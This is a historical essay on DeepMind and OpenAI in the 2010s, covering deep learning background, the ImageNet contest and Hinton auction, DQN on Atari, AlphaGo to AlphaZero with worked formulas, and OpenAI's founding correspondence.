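# OpenAI and DeepMind before generative AI became a business

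## AI research before these laboratories, and who else was in the field

DeepMind and OpenAI were the two laboratories that, in the 2010s, named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal and secured substantial funding to pursue it. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit. For most of the decade, neither had much to sell to the public. They hired researchers, published papers, built programs that played games, and argued about who should control AGI if it were ever built.

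That pre-commercial period ended on 11 June 2020, when OpenAI (2020) opened an interface through which outside developers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. In a post that September, OpenAI (2020) called the interface its "first commercial product". The test version was free for its first two months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, so the product launched before OpenAI began charging for it. The launch is still the natural end date for the period. In the launch post, OpenAI described products as one way to raise enough money for its mission, and defended keeping the model on its own servers, partly because it could then cut off customers who misused it. The date fits DeepMind less well, since DeepMind had a corporate parent from 2014 and no comparable launch. Most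 of the public didn't notice these changes until November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and compute

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review in *Nature*, liken to knobs. A network that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets takes in the pixel values and produces a score for each category. At first the scores are useless. The training program compares them with the correct label and computes an error. It then works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and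 with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes down by 0.02. The program does this for millions of weights at once, over many small batches of examples, until the error stops falling.

Deep learning means doing this with many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The network learns these stages during training. That was the attraction, because engineers had previously spent years writing such detectors by hand. LeCun and colleagues explain the need for depth with the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may share very little pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A network with too few layers, fed raw pixels,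 cannot classify the two Samoyeds together and the wolf separately.

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. A system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, a professor at Montreal, compared the difficulty to getting a grade on a test without the answers or any reason for the grade. Similarly, a program learning the video game Pong gets the picture on the screen and the score, but the score doesn't show which of the last hundred paddle movements won the point. When the opponent is a copy of the same program, researchers call this self-play.

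Both methods use compute, the processing needed to train or run a system (the word also covers the chips that supply it). Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, and graphics processors, or GPUs, which Nvidia and others had developed for video games, do many of these in parallel. LeCun and colleagues estimated that this made the work 10 to 20 times faster. Google later designed its own chips for the purpose, called TPUs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gathered figures for 121 milestone systems built between 1952 and 2022. Before deep learning, the compute behind such systems doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly in step with the improvement of chips. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months. Over five years, doubling every six months multiplies the total by about a thousand, compared with about six for doubling every two years. Chips did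 not improve fast enough to supply this growth, so it also required buying more of them.

### Why few researchers named AGI as their goal

In 2008 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, submitted his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano, Switzerland. Legg (2008) wrote that the topic of machines cleverer than people was "almost taboo" among researchers. This was because promises of general intelligence had twice embarrassed the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Progress fell short, funders asked why, and the cuts that followed began what researchers call the AI winter. Expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, brought money back in the early 1980s but also disappointed. By the 1990s many people in speech recognition or image processing avoided the words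 "artificial intelligence" and stressed how practical and limited their work was.

Neural networks also carried a stigma. LeCun and colleagues recall that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned them by the late 1990s, believing that training would get stuck at settings where the error was still high but no small change would reduce it. In practice, large networks rarely have this problem. A group brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research revived the approach around 2006, but even then some authors removed the phrase "neural network" from their papers before submitting them, according to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021). A company that set out in 2010 to reach AGI with neural networks was therefore pursuing two unfashionable ideas.

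The few people who did name the goal mostly knew one another. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined a theoretical agent, AIXI, that with infinite computing power would learn to act optimally wherever a general agent can. Legg derived a measure of intelligence from this. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more, but an agent has to do well in many of them. Nobody can compute the sum, but it is a precise definition of what "general" might mean, and DeepMind's later test on dozens of different video games looks like a rough practical version of it. Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, two of the colleagues Legg thanks in his thesis, later worked at DeepMind.

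Legg argued that people should prepare for intelligent machines because nobody could rule them out and their consequences would be so large. A common rough estimate put the brain at 10^16 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2008 managed 10^15. Even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, Legg reckoned, a big enough computer would be about ten years away. In his thesis, Legg pointed to one organisation working on how to prepare, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote about how to make powerful AI safe and had not yet published in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. The sums involved were small. Legg won a prize of $10,000 from the institute's Canadian namesake, according to Lecture List, a calendar of public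 talks.

Legg was promoting research on human-level AI, so he had a motive to stress how neglected it was, and he also recorded signs of growing acceptance, such as workshops on the subject at major conferences. But researchers' wariness was real, and similar doubts persisted in the technology industry. Even after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the start-up founder Chris Nicholson told Fortune that in Silicon Valley AGI was "a kind of religious argument".

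### ImageNet and the first hirings

Companies began to pay for deep learning because of an image-recognition contest that had nothing to do with AGI. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs labelled by hand. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition using part of it, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same data and was tested on the same unseen images, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, so nobody could win by choosing an easy test. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning figure was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

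In 2012 one team entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had built it with him. It had 60 million weights and ran on GPUs. Its error was 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls this a "turning point" and reports that the vast majority of entries a year later used the same kind of network. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, against roughly 5% for a trained person, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

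Industry knew about deep learning before AlexNet. Speech researchers had set records with deep networks from 2009, and by 2012 Android phones ran a version. The ImageNet contest publicly compared AlexNet with other methods, and no computer-vision group could dismiss the result. The method depended mainly on data and processing power, and large internet companies had more of both than any university.

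Within weeks, according to Metz, the Chinese search company Baidu offered $12 million for a few years' work from Hinton and the two students. Hinton asked whether other firms might bid, set up a company called DNNresearch with three people and no product, and auctioned it by email from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe in December 2012, during the field's main conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind, then two years old, offered shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although Baidu was still bidding. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* gave no price, but said that Krizhevsky and Sutskever had moved to Google, while Hinton kept a university post in Toronto and would spend several months of the year at Google's California headquarters. Peter Norvig, a research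 director at Google, later told MIT Technology Review that the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's had persuaded Hinton.

On 9 December 2013, Yann LeCun of New York University announced that he would direct a new AI laboratory at Facebook while remaining a part-time professor. Drobnis (2013) reprinted his post in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*. The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning?* presented the move as Mark Zuckerberg's response to Google and noted that the laboratory's New York office was a couple of blocks from LeCun's old one.

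The prices make sense given how few people there were to hire. Bengio guessed in early 2014 that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen. Peter Lee, head of Microsoft Research, compared such experts' pay to that of a first-year professional quarterback. The figure of 50 is an impression more than a count, because "expert" has no fixed meaning and both men were talking to journalists about a market in which they had an interest. But the rise in spending also suggests a shortage. Technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times the figure for 2010, according to the Economist article *Million-dollar babies* (2016). Bengio stayed in Montreal, saying that ten times the salary would not bring more happiness, and planned to increase his graduate students from four to fifteen because companies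 were running out of recruits.

### The other organisations of the decade

Google Brain began in 2011 under Andrew Ng, Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean, and Hinton's group later joined it. Brain built TensorFlow, a free toolkit for training networks, and its staff helped invent the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Google owned two leading AI laboratories for nine years, until it merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023.

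Facebook AI Research, which LeCun directed, published its work openly and released PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow that many academics came to prefer. In his announcement, LeCun described major advances in AI as a long-term aim. Press coverage, such as *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), focused more on the social network's store of data.

Microsoft Research was founded in 1991 and worked across all of computer science. Its Beijing laboratory built ResNet, which won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57%. Microsoft pursued a general AI system outside the company, by investing in OpenAI. Fortune described the investment as entry into an arms race with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

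Baidu lost the auction but opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and hired Ng from the United States a year later. *Deep Image* (2015), a paper by Baidu researchers, described an attempt to improve image recognition by using larger computing clusters, an approach the American companies were also taking.

The Allen Institute for AI opened in Seattle in 2014 with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. It was a non-profit, like OpenAI at its start, but it worked on narrower problems such as answering school science questions and searching research papers.

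The revival of neural networks came from universities in Toronto, Montreal and New York. Stanford and Berkeley also had strong AI groups and were close to Silicon Valley. The University of Alberta was a centre of reinforcement learning. The institute near Lugano where Legg studied had worked on neural networks through the years when they attracted little support. These groups trained most of the people the companies hired.

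### What the evidence is worth

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from old emails that the organisation and Elon Musk, one of its founders, have published to support their cases since Musk sued it in 2024. The emails are better evidence than later recollection because they date from the time and were not meant for the public. But each side picks the messages that help its case, and a thread may not mention the phone call that settled the matter. The emails show what one person wrote on a given day, but they are poor evidence of what the founders believed as a group.

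As a British company, DeepMind filed yearly audited accounts, which include figures for staff costs that are hard to get elsewhere. Most of its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet at prices set within the group, so its profit or loss is a poor guide to what the research would have earned on an open market. OpenAI, as an American non-profit, had to make its tax return public. The return lists donations and the pay of the best-paid staff, with legal penalties for false statements, but it appears long after the year it covers. It also covers less of OpenAI from 2019, when most of the work moved into a company that files no such return.

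The scenes in this history come from journalists. Metz describes Hinton typing at a laptop on an upturned waste bin and hiding a home-made humidifier from a visiting bidder, details that can only have come from people in the room. Hinton had signed contracts not to name the bidders, and the university never disclosed the price, so the $44 million figure rests on Metz's reporting. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a reconstruction for the New York Times, starts from Musk's birthday party in 2015, eight years earlier. Accounts like these tend to favour the people who talked to reporters, and they are written by people who know how the story ended. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, appeared in 2026, when Google was doing well again. According to the summary in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026),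 Hassabis already knew when DeepMind was sold that whoever could afford the race would win it. That may be true, but a letter from 2014 would be better evidence of what he thought then.

The laboratories' own papers are the most reliable source for what a system did and how its builders trained it. They are weaker on cost and failed attempts, and they describe results as favorably as the numbers allow. The *Nature* review, which Hinton co-wrote with two others, credits AlexNet with "almost halving" the error of its best competitors, but the error fell from 26.2% to 16.4%, a cut of a little over a third.

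## DeepMind from start-up to AlphaGo, 2010 to 2017

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research institute at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had made commercial video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had come from Lugano after writing a thesis on machine intelligence. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's family who had helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims and had no training in AI. The three men founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build one system that could learn almost any task.

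### The first investors

Few investment funds would pay for research on AGI in 2010, so the founders went to people who already took the idea seriously. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an American conference about machines that might outthink people. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who introduced them to Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. This account comes from *Book Review*, an essay about *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, in the newsletter Millicosm. According to *Book review*, another essay about the biography, on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because DeepMind was so clearly a contrarian bet.

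Thiel was less comfortable with London, and compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. According to *Book Review* in the newsletter AI Book Review, Hassabis wanted to prove that Britain could produce a company of this kind, and expected to recruit Europe's best researchers without much competition. The Millicosm reviewer thinks Mallaby overemphasises the boldness of choosing London, since it is a global financial centre of ten million people. The argument about recruitment is stronger, because DeepMind had about three years before American companies started bidding for European deep-learning researchers.

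Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also invested. So did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who became an adviser to DeepMind. Musk later said he had invested more to keep an eye on AI than to make money from it, and Tallinn worried about what very capable machines might do. Some of DeepMind's early money therefore came from people who thought its goal was dangerous and wanted to be close to whoever reached it.

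### Learning Atari games from the screen

By the end of 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called its neural network a deep Q-network, or DQN. The program received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick actions, but no information about objects such as balls or paddles.

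The console produced colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. DeepMind's software turned them grey, shrank and cropped them to 84 by 84, and stacked the latest four together, since a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack went into a network that produced a number, called the Q-value, for each available action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because the calculation multiplies them by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At first the program chose every action at random. The random share then fell gradually to one action in ten, and the rest of the time the program took the action with the highest Q-value. It kept some random actions so that it would try things it would otherwise have ignored.

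At the start the Q-values are meaningless, and no one can supply the right ones. The program gets round this by checking each guess against another guess that it makes one step later, when it has slightly more information. Suppose it is in situation *s*, takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′. The target for its earlier estimate is then

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

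where the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available in the new situation. The second term is still an estimate, but *r* is a real reward, so the target contains a little more truth than the number it corrects.

In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network might give "move left" a Q-value of 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and *r* is 1. On the next screen, the network's Q-values are 1.5 for moving left, 1.8 for moving right and 1.2 for staying still. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62, so the first estimate was 0.62 too low. Training then adjusts each weight to reduce the square of that error. For a weight with a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the change is 0.01 × 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.0031. Over many such updates, the value of a reward spreads to earlier actions. If the action that wins a point is worth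 1, the action before it comes to be worth 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The program doesn't have to work out which paddle movement won a point in Pong, because positions that lead to good positions gradually gain value.

Q-learning was an old method with a poor record when combined with neural networks. Standard training assumes that examples are independent, but successive screens of a game are almost identical. The program's behaviour also determines what it sees next. If the network starts to favour moving left, most of its new examples come from the left side of the screen, and the errors in its estimates can keep growing. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, an idea that Mnih and colleagues credit to a 1993 report on robots by Long-Ji Lin. The program stored its recent steps in a memory of one million frames and drew 32 of them at random for each update. Each batch therefore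 mixed moments from many games, and the program could learn from the same experience many times. When researchers switched replay off, performance became much worse, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

Mnih and colleagues tested the program on seven games, using the same network and, except in Space Invaders, the same settings. The program looked at only every fourth frame to save time, but the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible at that interval, so for that game it looked at every third. The scores below are averages, except for the human scores, which are medians.

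| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human player on three of the seven games, though that player was not especially strong. The paper describes an expert, but the human scores come from about two hours of play on each game, and the expert typically lost at Pong. DQN's losses are more informative. On Seaquest, where a player has to plan further ahead, it scored about 6% of the human figure. The paper claims a record on every game except Space Invaders, where an evolved program that was given the positions of objects on the screen had once done better.

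In February 2015 *Nature* published a larger version of the work, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which covered 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. The new version computed its targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, so that the targets did not change with every update. DQN still made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. Random actions almost never get that far, so the program had no reward to learn from.

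DeepMind presented DQN as a step towards general intelligence, and the same learning method worked on many games. But each network was trained on only one game and could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. DeepMind did not publish a system that succeeded on the full set of 57 Atari games until 2020.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind had to pay researchers whom much richer companies also wanted, and it had no product to bring in revenue. By late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest more. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and calls the second objection bizarre for 2012. It seems less bizarre given the auction of Hinton's company that December, since an investor who wanted ideas that nobody else would fund had reason to look elsewhere.

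According to the same review, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. The reviewer concludes that he accepted losing control so that he could work as a scientist. Musk tried and failed to buy the company, and Facebook was also interested. On 26 January 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google was paying more than $500 million. Other reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. If Yoshua Bengio was right that DeepMind employed about a dozen deep-learning experts, $500 million came to roughly $40 million per expert.

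In *Genius Makers*, Metz treats these years as an arms race that drew in Google, Microsoft, Facebook and later OpenAI. On that reading, Google bought DeepMind partly to keep its people from going to Facebook. The founders' reasons for preferring Google are clearer from the terms than from the price. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, leave DeepMind in London and give it a degree of independence. These terms suggest that the founders expected to go on running their own laboratory. The arrangement did not satisfy them for long, since they later sought autonomy.

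DeepMind could perhaps have raised another round of investment and stayed independent for a few more years, but it would have struggled to do its best-known work. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, it ran on Google's TPUs, which outside companies could not yet rent.

### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997 by examining huge numbers of possible continuations, but this approach did not work for Go. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. A Go position offers about 250, and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences. Go positions are also hard to judge. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but whether a Go stone is worthless or decisive may depend on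 what happens fifty moves later.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of neural network that reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few promising moves. A value network predicts the winner from a given position, so the program does not have to search to the end of the game.

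DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human players' next moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. It predicted correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then trained the network to win rather than to predict human moves, by having it play against earlier versions of itself and making the winning side's moves more likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games.

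DeepMind first trained the value network on all the positions from a set of human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share a result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The main stages of training took about a month in total on 50 GPUs.

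AlphaGo chooses a move by using both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations thousands of times. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search records the average result so far, *Q*(*s*,*a*), and the number of visits, *N*(*s*,*a*). The policy network gives the move a probability, *P*(*s*,*a*). The search follows the move with the largest value of *Q* plus a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). Suppose one move has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine visits, while another has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and two visits. If the bonus is exactly *P*/(1 + *N*), their totals are 0.54 and 0.55. The search tries the second move, despite its lower average, because having fewer visits gives it a larger bonus.

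The program evaluates each new position with the value network and with a rollout, a game played to the end using very fast but less accurate move choices. It averages the two results and passes the average back up the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move the search has visited most. DeepMind found that the policy network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger, self-trained one, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. The self-trained network was more useful for generating games to train the value network.

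AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version, which used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. Fan Hui also won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, which suggests that AlphaGo was beatable at that point. Silver and colleagues wrote that it played at the level of the strongest human players, but the match could not establish this, because Fan Hui held only the second professional rank and the highest is the ninth.

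The match against Lee Sedol was much better evidence of AlphaGo's strength. Lee had won 18 international titles, and the games were played in public in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo won four of the five. In the second game, many commentators thought its 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after badly misjudging the position that followed Lee's 78th move. DeepMind's internal testing had not removed this weakness, which Lee found within a few days.

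### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. That May it beat Ke Jie, the world's highest-ranked player, by three games to nil. DeepMind then examined how much human knowledge AlphaGo needed. In October it presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its only input was the stones on the board, including recent positions, whereas earlier versions had also received hand-made features such as whether a move would capture stones in a particular pattern. AlphaGo Zero used one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions, and it did not use rollouts (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

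The network starts with random weights. For each position *s* it produces a list of move probabilities **p** and a prediction *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A tree search then uses these numbers to look ahead and arrives at its own move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, *z*. Training then reduces

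(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages very large weights θ. For example, suppose the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it falls as the prediction rises. Suppose too that the network gave two moves equal probability, while the search preferred one of them by 70% to 30%. The second term is then 0.69, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network matches the search. So the network learns to guess at once what the search had to work out, and the next search starts from better guesses.

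*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three hours of training the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to nil. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to prefer some that were new to people. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons.

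To measure the effect of human data, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day, which is good evidence that imitation limits a system. Most of the improvement over the version that beat Lee, however, came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, that version scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, 5,185. Master already used the new algorithm and network design but still learned from human games and hand-made features. In separate tests, replacing the old type of network with a residual network, the design used in ResNet, added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks added about another 600.

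DeepMind wanted general methods, so it mattered more that AlphaGo Zero needed so little knowledge of Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed much of the Go-specific design that remained. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess. Its search settings had been tuned for Go, and it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero used none of this and learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with almost identical settings. As with the Atari program, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

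AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, because both sides had exactly one minute for each move, and that it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions while running 64 parallel threads. AlphaZero also won a longer match that DeepMind ran under more normal conditions for the version of the paper published in *Science* in December 2018. It beat the shogi program Elmo, winning 90 games, drawing two and losing eight. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, but it did not play the much stronger version trained for 40 days.

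The hardware that each program used during a match fell sharply.

| Program | Best-known result | Hardware in play | Used human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4 TPUs | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 100–0 against the 2016 version | 4 TPUs | No |
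| AlphaZero, 2017 | Unbeaten in 100 games against Stockfish | 4 TPUs | No |

These figures can be misleading because they leave out training. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its self-play games and another 64 of a newer type to train the networks. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, at 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is more than twelve years of continuous play, so DeepMind must have run around 1,500 games at a time. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that the program had needed vastly more games than Lee had played in a lifetime, and that Google's computing power was still essential. The same article mentions a paper in which OpenAI had solved Atari games with a far simpler method, making small changes to a solution and keeping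 those that helped. DeepMind had found a way to turn large amounts of compute into skill, provided that someone could write down the rules of the game exactly and simulate it with little compute. Domingos's point and OpenAI's result both count against calling this an efficient way to learn.

### How DeepMind did research

Games suited DeepMind because they come with a score, run faster than real time, and have strong human players for comparison. Hassabis also knew the games industry well. DeepMind always described games as preparation for other problems, and Silver and Hassabis named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as ones that similar techniques might solve. The company did take up protein folding with AlphaFold, but that system learned from structures biologists had already determined, not from self-play.

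DeepMind also said that neuroscience guided its work. Hassabis and colleagues later presented experience replay as an idea inspired by the brain, where the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, replays recent events during rest. The 2013 Atari paper does not mention this inspiration. It credits Lin's work on robots, and none of its 26 references is a study of the brain. DeepMind employed neuroscientists, and neuroscience may have shaped which ideas its founders found promising, but in the published record the company's early successes come mainly from reinforcement learning and the Toronto school of neural networks.

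The team behind the Atari paper came from several small research traditions that had rarely had the money to work at scale, and DeepMind had brought them together in one office. Volodymyr Mnih had earned a doctorate at Toronto, and David Silver had studied reinforcement learning at Alberta. Martin Riedmiller, a German professor, had invented neural fitted Q-learning, which the paper describes as perhaps the most similar earlier method. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra were Legg's colleagues from Lugano. DeepMind continued to hire this way after the sale. In October 2014 it took on seven researchers from Oxford, including three professors who kept part-time posts there. In 2017 it opened its first office outside Britain, in Edmonton, led by three University of Alberta professors. One of them was Richard Sutton, who had written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto.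 Part-time posts let universities keep some of their teachers, but the research increasingly happened inside the company.

Small groups with academic freedom worked alongside larger teams that had a set target. Seven people wrote the first Atari paper, while twenty wrote the AlphaGo paper. The AlphaGo paper's notes on contributions resemble an engineering plan, with one group designing the search, another the neural networks and a third the testing system. Two of the twenty worked for Google outside DeepMind. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, left to help found OpenAI between the paper's submission in November 2015 and its publication in January 2016. Fan Hui became a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper after losing to AlphaGo.

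DeepMind aimed to publish its main results in *Nature* and *Science*, although computer scientists usually publish at conferences. By 2020 it had produced more than a thousand papers, thirteen of them in those two journals. These papers brought the company a great deal of attention and helped it recruit, but they also gave competitors useful information. Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero from the published description and released its version, ELF OpenGo, in 2018. Training it took about 2,000 GPUs, so few universities could have repeated the work.

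Axios, in its article on the biography, credits Google's money with giving DeepMind's scientists the freedom to do long-term research with less worry about revenue. Mallaby told Axios that the "classic criticism" of Hassabis is that a messianic wish to be the person who brings AI to the world "distorts DeepMind's mission". The AI Book Review essay mentions fallings-out with Suleyman and an unresolved tension between business, safety and the pursuit of superintelligence. According to the LessWrong reviewer, DeepMind also underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. DeepMind had spent years beating champions with carefully designed agents, so it had less reason than most to expect that the next big advance would be a much larger language model.

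## The founding of OpenAI as a non-profit, 2015 to 2016

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk. He had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", using a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world, and guessed that many of the field's best 50 people would join. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' published correspondence.

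### From the first plan to the launch

A month later Altman sent Musk more detail. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. It would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups as well as a salary, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted a continuing discussion about which work to open-source and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

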